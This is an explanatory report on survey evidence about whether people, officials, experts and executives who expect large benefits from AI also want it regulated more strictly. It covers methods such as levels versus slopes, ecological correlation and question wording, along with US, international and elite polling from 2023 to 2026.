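# Why optimism about a technology and support for regulating it can rise together

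## What does it mean for optimism and support for regulation to rise together?

Pollsters use different questions to measure optimism about a technology and support for regulating it. Many people who expect large benefits from artificial intelligence (AI) also want governments to regulate it more strictly, although people often treat the two attitudes as opposites. Similar combinations appear in the histories of medicines, biotechnology and drones.

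Political argument usually puts people who are enthusiastic about a technology on one side and people who want to regulate it on the other. At an international summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*). The publication Transformer, which tracks election spending by AI-focused political committees, similarly sorted the committees into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". Together they spent $72.3 million on the US midterm elections of November 2026.

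In *The AI Factions*, a guide to the groups behind that money, Gage (2026) argues that the labels hide who is on each side. The AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to a "pro-safety" nonprofit in a network whose backers want binding rules on leading AI developers now. Anthropic builds and sells advanced AI, so it presumably expects a lot from the technology. Other "pro-safety" money came from groups that object to the people who control AI, not to the technology.

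Optimism means expecting a technology to bring large benefits. An optimist can also expect many harms. For example, a doctor may expect AI to find cancers earlier but also to leak patients' records. Support for regulation means wanting binding public rules for a technology, or more of them than exist now.

Such rules include disclosure requirements, compulsory testing or audits, licences, liability for damage, and bans. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) lists disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as the four common proposals. In the United States, one measure before Congress would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A draft bill would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To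 Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The European Union's AI Act bans some uses and places others under close oversight (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025, *Understanding support for AI regulation*).

It is not always obvious what counts as more regulation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms but also override state AI laws. Two people who both want more regulation could reasonably disagree about whether that draft would increase it.

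### Four separate claims

The statement that optimism and support for regulation rise together can mean any of the following:

- Most optimists want more rules. This is a claim about a level, the share of a group that holds a view.
- More optimistic people want more rules than less optimistic people do. This is a claim about a slope, the change in support as one moves from less to more optimistic people.
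- Average optimism and average support for rules both grow over the years. This is co-movement.
- Countries with more optimistic populations also have populations that want more rules.

Each can be true while the others are false. The table below describes 1,000 invented people.

| | Want more rules | Do not want more rules | Total | Share wanting more rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect large benefits | 240 | 160 | 400 | 60% |
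| Do not expect large benefits | 480 | 120 | 600 | 80% |
| Everyone | 720 | 280 | 1,000 | 72% |

Sixty percent of optimists want more rules, so the claim about the level is true. But 80% of the others want them too, so support is 20 percentage points lower among optimists and the slope is negative. A campaigner for stricter law could truthfully report the 60%, and an opponent the 20-point gap. The slope can also be positive when most optimists don't want more rules, as it would be if 45% of optimists and 30% of everyone else wanted them.

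High support for regulation among optimists shows that people can hold both attitudes at once, which is enough to undermine the idea of two opposed camps. It does not show that optimism gives anyone a reason to want rules. Evidence for that would be support that increases with optimism, along with a mechanism that explains the increase. For instance, rules might raise the share of a technology's possible benefits that people actually receive.

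### Why averages do not settle the matter

Suppose a newspaper reports only that 40% of people in the invented table expect large benefits and 72% want more rules. A reader can't tell from these totals how many optimists want more rules. Only 280 people in the whole population do not want them, so at least 120 of the 400 optimists must, and perhaps all 400 do. The share among optimists could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 100%, and the slope anywhere from 70 points downward to 47 points upward.

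In 1950 the sociologist Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* used 1930 US census figures to show that a correlation between groups can have the opposite sign from the correlation between individuals. About 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3% of the native-born, so among individuals foreign birth and illiteracy had a positive correlation of 0.118. Across the 48 states, however, the correlation between the percentage of residents who were foreign-born and the percentage who were illiterate was −0.526, because immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born were more likely to be able to read. Robinson explained that a correlation between groups depends only on each group's totals, while a correlation between individuals depends on how the two characteristics are combined within each group, which the totals don't determine.

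Comparisons of countries have the same weakness. *Mind the level* (Kuppens and Pollet, 2014) re-examined two published studies of nations. In one, more religious countries reported lower satisfaction with life (a correlation of −0.50), although studies of individuals show that more religious people tend to be more satisfied. In the other, older countries scored better on an environmental index, but the effect shrank by 54% and lost statistical significance once Kuppens and Pollet controlled for each country's region. Neighbouring countries share much of their history, so thirty countries are not thirty independent observations. A finding that optimistic countries want more AI rules could therefore reflect a few regions where people have both high hopes for AI and high confidence in the state. Within each of those countries, the optimists might still be the people who least want rules.

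Averages over time mislead in a similar way. Suppose that over a year the optimists in the invented population grow from 400 to 500, and support for more rules rises by ten points in both groups, to 70% among optimists and 90% among the rest. Average optimism rises from 40% to 50% and average support from 72% to 80%, even though optimists are still 20 points less likely to support more rules. Something else raised support in both groups, perhaps a year of heavy news coverage that made people more aware of what AI can do and how it can fail. Without that rise, the growing number of optimists would have lowered average support to 70%.

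Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* distinguishes surveys that question different people each time from panels, which question the same people repeatedly. Only a panel can show whether the people who became more optimistic about a technology also became more supportive of regulating it. Even data on overall trends in attitudes to AI are scarce. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes, and they found that inconsistent questions made surveys hard to compare.

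### How wording makes or hides the pattern

Pollsters ask about AI regulation in two main ways. Some ask whether AI needs regulation at all. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", and found strong support in all seven. Other pollsters ask whether the government has done too little, too much or about enough. Someone who thinks AI needs rules and is content with the existing ones will agree that AI requires regulation and also say that the government has done about enough. In the German survey that Cremaschi and colleagues analysed, interviewers asked 1,506 respondents in June 2023 both whether there should be legal requirements for AI and whether the EU's regulation was appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. A respondent could consistently want legal requirements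 and find the EU's too strict.

The choice between the two questions affects the measured relationship between optimism and support for regulation. If 95% of optimists and 97% of everyone else agree that AI needs regulation, the groups look almost identical, though they may differ widely over how strict the regulation should be. Asking whether the government has done too little produces more varied answers, but those answers also depend on the rules in force in that country at the time. When a parliament passes an AI law, some people will move from "too little" to "about right" without having changed their minds, and a chart of the results will show support for regulation falling.

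Questions about optimism have a different fault, which is that many pollsters use a single scale from opportunity to risk. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and also to put millions out of work ends up in the middle of that scale, and so does someone who expects it to do very little. Middle answers are common. In a January 2023 US survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 46% expected equal amounts of harm and good. Separate questions about benefits and harms would tell these two kinds of people apart. The German questionnaire again had both versions, with one item offering the answers "risk", "opportunity" and "both", and separate statements on, for example, benefits in healthcare and the fear that AI will become uncontrollable.

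Adding fears to the invented 1,000 people shows how much this matters. Suppose 200 of the 400 who expect large benefits also expect large harms, and 180 of them want more rules. Of the 200 optimists who expect little harm, 60 want more rules. Among the other 600, suppose 400 expect large harms, of whom 360 want more rules, and 200 expect little of either, of whom 120 do. These figures add up to the earlier table, with its 20-point gap. On a single scale from opportunity to risk, the opportunity end holds only the 200 people who expect benefits and little harm, and 30% of them want more rules. The risk end holds the 400 who expect harms and little benefit, and 90% of them do. The gap is now 60 points, though nobody's opinions have changed. Among the people who expect large harms, 90% of both optimists and non-optimists want more rules, so fear accounts for much of what would look like an effect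 of optimism on the single scale.

Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals, each aimed at either innovation or safety. Respondents chose the safety proposals more often, by 12 percentage points. These choices show which aim people put first, but not whether they want both. When the same respondents rated the proposals one at a time, even the less popular kinds scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. Lundgren and Tallberg also found more support for regulation among people who see AI as a high risk, but this does not show that support falls as optimism rises, because optimists may see a high risk too.

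People also tend to agree with whatever sounds reasonable. *Preliminary survey results* (Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, 2023), published by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports overwhelming agreement in the US and Europe that AI needs careful management. In an earlier survey, 43% of respondents in Austria tended to agree with such a statement about AI and robots and another 43% totally agreed, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*. Someone who opposes every AI law now under discussion could also agree, since careful management might mean management by the companies themselves.

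Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Hill and Roberts measured it in six surveys in the United States and China for their 2023 paper, *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*. They gave some respondents a statement and others its negation, so that without the bias both versions would yield the same rate of belief. On some questions the original wording inflated the estimate by 40 or 50 points. The bias also distorted correlations between opinions and personal characteristics, because some kinds of people agree more readily than others. For some rumours, the gap between the political parties halved when the wording was reversed.

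That second effect could produce a positive slope even where no relationship exists. Suppose optimism and support for rules are unrelated among 1,000 people, of whom 40% are optimistic and 60% favour rules. If 200 of them agree with every statement they read and the other 800 answer sincerely, a pollster will count 520 optimists, of whom 75% appear to want rules, and 480 others, of whom 60% do. Reversed statements guard against this. An October 2022 survey in the 2025 review by Dreksler and colleagues used the statement "AI regulation is not needed", and 71% disagreed, so a habit of agreeing would have lowered the support that survey measured.

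The effect of question wording varies a good deal by topic. The polling company YouGov gave random groups of Britons different questions about government help for Ukraine. Between 22% and 24% agreed that the government was not doing enough, while 17% chose "too little" when they could also choose "too much" or "about the right amount". Loaded wording had a larger effect in a question about the European Convention on Human Rights, where 38% of respondents agreed with leaving when the statement supplied a reason to, compared with 20% who favoured leaving when asked a neutral question. On AI, YouGov found in April 2023 that support for a six-month pause in some development was 57%, 61% and 60% across three wordings, with and without arguments. A shift of five to seven points would not turn a large majority for AI rules into a minority, but it could easily create or erase a slope of the same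 size.

### Three proposed explanations

There are three main competing explanations for why people or companies that expect much from a technology might also want it regulated. The first is that rules raise trust and trust raises use, so those who want the benefits want the rules. The second, more suspicious explanation is that incumbents, the companies already established in a market, gain from rules that burden competitors more than themselves, which is known as raising rivals' costs. The third is that companies may accept rules to keep their licence to operate, the informal public acceptance they need in addition to legal permits.

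## Do people who expect more from AI want more regulation of it?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from the United States, where pollsters asked about AI and its regulation many times in 2025 and 2026. A few international surveys cover other countries.

### How many optimists want more rules

According to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026 and 12% wanted less. Smaller majorities of frequent AI users (62%) and people who love the technology (57%) also wanted more.

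The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a lower figure. The centre, part of the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 US adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026. It asked whether AI's impact on the country over the next ten years would be positive or negative, and whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. About 46% of the 238 people who expected a positive impact chose "too little", compared with 65% of all respondents. The margin of error for a group that small is about eight points, so a narrow majority is possible.

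Of the most optimistic, 53% thought the government had done about the right amount, and only 4% thought it had done too much. People who are content with current policy may still support a new rule when a pollster describes one, and there is good evidence that many do. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted in September 2026, 86% of respondents said companies developing AI should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. In the same survey, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. Even if the other 14% were all optimists, 20 of every 34 optimists, or 59%, would still support the standards. The actual share is probably well above that, since some of the 14% presumably expect harm or have no opinion.

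The same arithmetic applies to a poll that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran that month. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half thought the same of promoting technological innovation, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Since only about two in ten adults did not give human control that priority, at least about three in five of those who prioritised innovation must have prioritised human control too.

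The share of people who count as optimists depends heavily on the question. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 Americans in February about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected it to be positive, 40% negative and 31% equally positive and negative. Similarly, 17% of Annenberg's respondents expected a positive impact on the country, but 57% expected a positive impact on medical research. Many people who expect large benefits must therefore have given mixed or even negative answers about AI's overall impact. Among Annenberg's respondents who gave mixed answers, 57% thought the government had done too little.

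The share of the public that wants more AI regulation depends on which answers a poll offers. When YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US citizens in the spring, 75% wanted AI to be more regulated, with 48% choosing "much more regulated" and 27% "somewhat more". In 2025 the Civic Health and Institutions Project, which surveys all 50 states, asked instead whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 41% answered "not far enough", 27% answered "too far", and more than a third were not sure. Many Americans who say they want more regulation in one poll might say they are not sure in another.

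### Whether support rises with optimism

Annenberg's tables also show how support changes from one end of the scale to the other.

| Expected impact of AI on the US | People | Government has done too little | About the right amount | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 84 | 43% | 53% | 4% |
| Somewhat positive | 154 | 47% | 46% | 8% |
| Equally positive and negative | 420 | 57% | 36% | 6% |
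| Somewhat negative | 264 | 79% | 14% | 6% |
| Very negative | 292 | 83% | 5% | 12% |

The slope is negative. The more people expect from AI, the less likely they are to think the government has done too little.

The top row describes only 84 people. For a share of 43% in a simple random sample of that size, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.43 × 0.57 / 84), or about 11 points. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also weighted the answers to match the US population, which reduces precision. It gives a design effect of 1.68, so its 1,330 interviews carry about as much information as 790 unweighted ones, and the margin for the top row widens to about 14 points. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* highlights the 53% majority of very optimistic people who called the present level of regulation about right, but the true figure could easily be anything from 39% to 67%.

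The slope is much more certain. The two optimistic rows combined give 46% and the two pessimistic rows combined give 81%, a gap of about 35 points with a margin of error of roughly nine.

Party politics explains a little of the gap. Republicans in the survey were more optimistic than Democrats (23% expected a positive impact, against 12%) and less likely to say that the government had done too little (53% against 77%). If views on regulation depended only on party, about 63% of optimists and 68% of pessimists would choose "too little", given the number of each in both parties. That five-point gap is a seventh of the actual one.

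Fear of harm probably affects support for regulation more than hope does. Support for more regulation is 14 points higher among the evenly divided than among the most optimistic, and another 22 points higher among the somewhat pessimistic, who expect more harm than good. This pattern would make sense if fear created most of the demand for rules and hope reduced it only slightly. However, Annenberg used a single scale from positive to negative, so nobody can tell from these answers how hope alone affects support.

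Twelve percent of the most pessimistic people thought the government had done too much, three times the share among the most optimistic. This doesn't fit a simple split between optimists who oppose regulation and pessimists who want it. Some of that 12 percent may dislike government intervention as much as they dislike AI.

Cremaschi and colleagues used the June 2023 survey of Germans to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers depend on which others. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on respondents' political alignment and on whether they thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. So two Germans with equally high hopes for AI could disagree about legal requirements because they judged the EU's plans differently.

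### Why frequent users are a poor stand-in for optimists

Pollsters more often publish results by how much people use AI than by what they expect from it. In October 2026 the University of Southern California surveyed 2,980 Americans, and 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) gives that share by how often people use AI: 73% of daily users, 77% of weekly users, 78% of monthly users, 84% of people who use it less often and 76% of those who never do. Among users, support falls as use increases, but only by 11 points, and people who never use AI don't fit this trend.

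People who use AI more tend to be more optimistic about it. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated its survey in June and July 2026, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 14% of light users and 9% of non-users. But an equal share of heavy users expected a negative impact. Many people use AI at work or school because they have to or because it saves them time, without thinking it will be good for the country.

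The survey found that 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little, compared with 71% of non-users. Only 29% of heavy users were optimists, so the 63% could include all of the optimists or none of them. A headline saying that AI's biggest users want more oversight is accurate, but it isn't evidence about people who expect a lot from AI. Navigator's figure of 57% among people who love AI is more relevant, and it is lower than the 62% among frequent users.

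### Income, education and age

Several pollsters publish both attitudes for the same social groups. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone.

| Group | Expect AI to do more good than harm in daily life | Say the government is not doing enough to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Household income under $50,000 | 26% | 74% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 38% | 74% |
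| $100,000 to $200,000 | 37% | 77% |
| Over $200,000 | 52% | 75% |
| No four-year degree | 31% | 71% |
| Four-year degree | 40% | 80% |
| Republicans | 39% | 59% |
| Democrats | 32% | 88% |

In this poll, optimism about AI doubles from the poorest households to the richest, while support for more regulation hardly changes. Graduates are more optimistic than non-graduates and also want more regulation. Republicans are more optimistic than Democrats but want much less regulation. The relationship between optimism and support for regulation is therefore flat, positive or negative depending on whether people are grouped by income, education or party.

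These comparisons don't show what optimists within each group want, the same weakness Robinson found in his census figures. Annenberg's spring survey contains a modern example. Among people aged 65 and over, 21% expected AI to have a positive impact and 73% thought the government had done too little. Among those aged 30 to 49, the figures were 20% and 57%. The oldest of the four age groups was the most hopeful, by a small margin, and wanted rules the most, even though hopeful individuals in the same survey wanted them least.

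Education could raise both expectations of AI and support for regulating it, because people who know more about AI may see more good uses for it and more ways for it to go wrong. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more likely to agree that it requires regulation, as were older, better-educated and richer people. Political ideology and trust in government made no significant difference. Lundgren and Tallberg did not test expected benefits as a predictor, so their results don't directly measure whether people who expect more from AI want more regulation.

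The surveys differ on how support for regulating AI varies with income. The largest, a 2025 study of trust in AI by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered 48,340 people in 47 countries. In it, 54% of high earners thought AI regulation was necessary, compared with 72% to 75% of people in other income groups. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support rose with income, and Quinnipiac found that it was about the same across income groups.

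Part of the explanation may be how the researchers combined countries. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people only with others in the same country. A single average over 47 countries could show high earners wanting less regulation simply because more of the people counted as high earners in their own country came from places where most people want less. The Melbourne study also recruited online, and in some emerging economies such samples tend to be younger, more urban and more educated. Its Nigerian respondents, for instance, were more urban and better educated than the general population. The income gap is large enough to take seriously, but it can't show that the people with most to gain from AI want fewer rules until someone reproduces it within single countries.

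### Hope, fear and rules since 2023

The best evidence that optimism and support for regulation have risen together comes from the polling firm Echelon Insights, which asked American voters identical questions in July 2023 and August 2025. James and Elbaum report in *How Do American Voters Feel About AI?* that voters went from calling AI harmful to humanity by a three-point margin to calling it helpful by a ten-point margin. The share who said they were worried fell from 49% to 40%. Support for regulation also grew, to 59%, with 27% opposed. The regulation question gave respondents an argument for regulating, the need to protect the public interest, and an argument against, the danger of doing more harm than good to a new industry.

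Hope about AI and support for regulating it grew in partly different groups. Hope grew fastest among voters under 50. It also grew among graduates, but not among people without degrees. Support for regulation grew among both younger and older voters, and most among Republicans. The voters who became more hopeful may therefore not be the ones whose support for regulation grew.

After that, people became more pessimistic about AI, but their demand for regulation did not fall. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell from 38% to 34%. The share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%. The rise in pessimism is too large to be chance. If the earlier survey had a similar margin of error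 to the later one, the rise in demand for regulation is only just outside the range of chance, and the fall in optimism is within it. By September, 34% still expected more good than harm.

Other pollsters found similar trends in 2026. In Navigator's polling, support for more regulation rose six points from December 2025 to October 2026. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) described support in December as similar across the parties, but by October Democrats (74%) were 13 points ahead of Republicans (61%). In February, 63% of Pew's respondents said that AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in late September, 64% of the 2,140 adults in an AP-NORC poll said it was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly.

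Annenberg's second survey is especially useful because 1,241 of the 1,320 people it interviewed in the summer of 2026 had also answered in the spring. The share who thought the government had done too little rose from 65% to 68%. Among the people who answered twice, the rise was 3.4 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 7.1), so it could be chance. The centre has so far published the change in each answer separately, not how changes in hope relate to changes in support for rules. Four months may also be too short to show a relationship, since expectations barely moved overall and most people's stayed much the same.

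In the United States, demand for regulation grew while hope was rising and kept growing when hope stalled and fear rose, so hope probably didn't drive it. Growing attention fits the dates better. The share of Pew's respondents who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026. In Navigator's polls, the share of Americans who named AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on rose from 7% to 21% in ten months. A person who has just begun to think of AI as important might reasonably expect more from it and also want it regulated. But many other things changed in those years, including AI's abilities, and the polls can't separate their effects from the effect of attention.

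Pew found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively in February 2026, up from 62% in August 2024. In both years, 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. USC researchers found that 71% did not trust large technology companies at all to do what is best for society when they build data centres, and described this distrust as a key predictor of wanting regulation. Demand for rules can rise with distrust of companies whether or not people expect the technology to do much good.

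### Comparing countries

Ipsos's yearly AI Monitor poll shows hope rising more steadily worldwide than in the United States. Across about 30 countries, the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in the spring 2025 survey of 23,216 adults. The share who said these products make them nervous also rose, to 52%. In 2025, 79% said products that use AI should have to disclose it, including a majority in every country. Stanford HAI gives no earlier figure for disclosure, so these surveys can't show whether demand for rules has grown along with hope.

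People in China and Indonesia are the most excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans tend to be less excited and more nervous. People in the hopeful countries of Southeast Asia also trust their own governments to regulate AI. In Singapore 81% do, compared with 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed. But trusting a government to regulate well is different from wanting more regulation. A Singaporean who thinks the government already regulates AI well may see no need for more rules, while an American who wants strict rules may doubt that their government can enforce them.

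Two studies surveyed people in many countries about whether AI needs regulation. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 86% of Finns thought it did, compared with 48% of Indians. More than 80% of Indian employees used AI regularly at work, and trust in it was also high. In most European countries about half of employees did, and trust was between 40% and 48%. On this evidence, support for regulation was lower in the country with more enthusiasm for AI.

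In Lundgren and Tallberg's December 2025 survey, support for regulating AI was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and lowest in South Africa and India. China was among the most excited countries in the Ipsos survey, while the United Kingdom and the United States were among the least. With only seven countries, a single exception can obscure a trend.

Country rankings also change with the question. In 2026, Ipsos and Google asked people in 21 countries whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI or to protect industries through regulation. Overall, 58% chose advancement and 41% chose protection. India and South Africa, which had the least support for regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, were among the few countries where more people chose protection. Shielding industries that AI might disrupt is only one use of regulation,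 and an Indian worker could want that protection but see no need for safety rules.

Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment separates some of these aims by having respondents choose between hypothetical proposals. Each proposal either promoted innovation or protected safety, relied on either government or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents judged proposals for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading a balanced account of the benefits and risks in each area. They preferred safety to innovation in all three areas, and this preference was about four times as strong as their preferences on the other two features.

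The preference for safety was strong in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, more modest in India, and too weak in China to rule out chance (p = 0.072). People in China supported regulation as strongly as people in the other countries, but did not clearly want it to put safety first. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people care more about growth from technology in countries that have large AI industries and are at earlier stages of development. If so, high hopes for AI may affect the kind of regulation people want more than whether they want it.

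Differences within countries are consistent with this. Lundgren and Tallberg compared "elite" respondents, those with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, with everyone else. The elite group had a weaker preference for safety over innovation, but a stronger preference for government authority over company authority. They were thus more inclined than others to want public rules that leave room for innovation. The comparison was exploratory and measured social position rather than hopes for AI, but it is a reason to look at surveys of officials, experts and executives as well as the general public.

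### Which of the four claims hold

People who are optimistic about AI are much less likely than pessimists to want more regulation of it, but whether a majority of American optimists support regulation depends on how pollsters ask. Most support binding safety standards when a pollster describes them, and 57% of people who love AI want more regulation. However, slightly fewer than half of the people who expect AI to have a positive impact say the government has done too little. Average optimism and average support for regulation both rose in the United States from 2023 to 2025, but support for regulation then kept rising while optimism did not. Comparisons between countries show no consistent relationship between the two.

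Any explanation therefore has to show why so many people who expect a lot from AI accept regulation, or actively want it, when their hopes seem to give them less reason to. It doesn't have to show that optimism makes people want rules.

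## Do officials, experts and executives combine optimism with support for rules?

Officials, researchers and company leaders have more influence over AI than most people do. Researchers and executives expect more from it than the public does, and in most surveys a majority of them want it regulated. Surveys of such people, called elite surveys, are harder to do well than national polls because nobody has a complete list of AI experts or company directors from which to draw a random sample. Most pollsters also publish only separate totals for optimism and for support for rules, rather than the share of people who hold both views.

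### Local officials lost hope and wanted more rules

The clearest counterexample to the idea that optimism and support for regulation rise together comes from American local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) uses two surveys of elected officials by the non-profit CivicPulse. Each survey drew a random sample of officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse received 524 complete responses in spring 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 504 from a new sample a year later.

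The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Over the same year, the share who expected AI's overall impact up to 2100 to be positive fell from 37% to 22%, and the share who expected it to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. The margin of error on each change is about six points, so chance is very unlikely to explain them.

Support for regulation rose from 43% to 68% among Republican officials and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which halved the gap between the parties. The party make-up of the samples doesn't explain the overall rise, since Republicans were a slightly larger share of the second sample. The difference between the two parties' increases was not statistically significant in Hatz and colleagues' regression, so Republicans may not have changed their minds more than Democrats.

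The fall in hope is less certain than the rise in support for rules. The question about AI's overall impact was also the outcome measure in a survey experiment, which may have affected the answers. Hatz and colleagues also asked about particular effects between 2025 and 2050, such as those on jobs, health and innovation, and found no significant change in any of them. Their index averaging ten possible benefits fell by about 0.2 points on a scale from −2 to 2, but the fall was significant only when they estimated the opinions of people who answered "don't know" instead of counting them as neutral. Still, neither overall measure suggests that hope rose.

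Hatz and colleagues also found almost no relationship between individual officials' support for regulation and the benefits they expected from AI, after allowing for party, education, age, gender, race, year and the kind of place they represented. Each step up the five-point scale of agreement with regulation went with a rise of 0.018 points in the index of benefits (95% confidence interval −0.026 to 0.062). An official who strongly agreed with regulation would score only 0.07 points higher than a similar official who strongly disagreed. Expected harms were slightly more strongly related to support for regulation, but this relationship was also small, and it was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

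Party mattered much more. In 2022, Republican officials scored about 0.7 points lower than similar Democrats on the scale of support for regulation, although the two parties had similar expectations of AI. Many officials may take their position on regulation from their party or their general view of government, whatever they think AI will do.

This flat slope is quite different from the steep negative one in Annenberg's survey of the public. Part of the difference may come from CivicPulse's survey design. To keep the survey short, CivicPulse gave each official only about six of the ten questions behind the benefits index, and Hatz and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically. That could obscure a modest relationship, but it is unlikely to hide one as steep as Annenberg's. The one hint of a positive slope was that officials who supported regulation expected slightly more progress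 in innovation and transport, but this result was also not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Many officials must combine optimism about AI with support for regulating it. Across the two years, 62% expected AI to increase innovation in the United States, and 72% thought the country would benefit from regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. At least 34% of officials must therefore have held both views, which is 55% of those who expected more innovation.

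These surveys are more than three years old. More than half of the officials thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half did not feel informed enough to make them. State and federal legislators, who write most AI law, may have different views. Hatz and colleagues knew of only one earlier survey of US policymakers about AI, which covered 690 local officials and was mostly about adopting the technology.

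### AI experts are hopeful but also worry about weak rules

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center report, compares the survey answers of 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 American adults. To find the experts, Pew emailed authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024 who lived in the United States. The experts answered between August and October 2024, and the public in August.

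Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts were also more likely to feel more excited than concerned about AI in daily life (47% against 11%). But when McClain and colleagues asked whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, 56% of experts and about six in ten of the public chose "not far enough".

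In Annenberg's survey, support for more regulation was 11 points lower among optimists than among people with mixed expectations, and 35 points lower than among pessimists. The share of optimists was 39 points higher among Pew's experts than among the public. If optimism had the same effect on experts as on everyone else, their support for more regulation would be 4 to 14 points lower than the public's. It was about four points lower, at the bottom of that range. The two surveys used different questions, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that something about experts offsets part of the effect of their optimism.

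Fear is one possible reason experts might combine optimism about AI with support for rules, since many are both hopeful and afraid. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. Asked in late 2023 about AI that outperforms humans, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Among these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The paper did not link these answers to opinions about regulation. It found that 70% of researchers wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, but someone can want that without wanting binding rules.

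People who work at AI companies expect even more. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions in August 2026. In the survey, 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. When Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US economic growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public.

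The published findings cover AI's abilities, productivity, jobs and growth, but not regulation. Anthropic funds groups that want binding rules, but that is weak evidence of what its employees want. Expecting AI to be powerful is different from expecting it to do good. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment.

### Executives and investors want more oversight than the public does

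Just Capital's *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) has the most striking figures on elite opinion. Just Capital, which studies what Americans expect of companies, surveyed 103 executives and board members in January 2026, all from organisations with at least 500 employees. It found them through the Gerson Lehrman Group, which sells access to expert consultants. It also surveyed 100 institutional investors, found through the research firm NewtonX, and 1,000 US adults who use AI or have some interest in it.

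Just Capital asked whether AI would be a net positive or negative for society within five years, and how much oversight AI should have compared with social media. Pew and Just Capital publish only separate totals for each question, so the table shows the lowest and highest possible shares of optimists who want more regulation.

| Group | Source | Hopeful about AI | Want more regulation | Lowest possible share of optimists | Highest possible share of optimists |
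|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | McClain and colleagues | 56% | 56% | 21% | 100% |
| Adults interested in AI | Just Capital | 66% | 59% | 38% | 89% |
| Executives | Just Capital | 90% | 78% | 76% | 87% |
| Investors | Just Capital | 94% | 79% | 78% | 84% |

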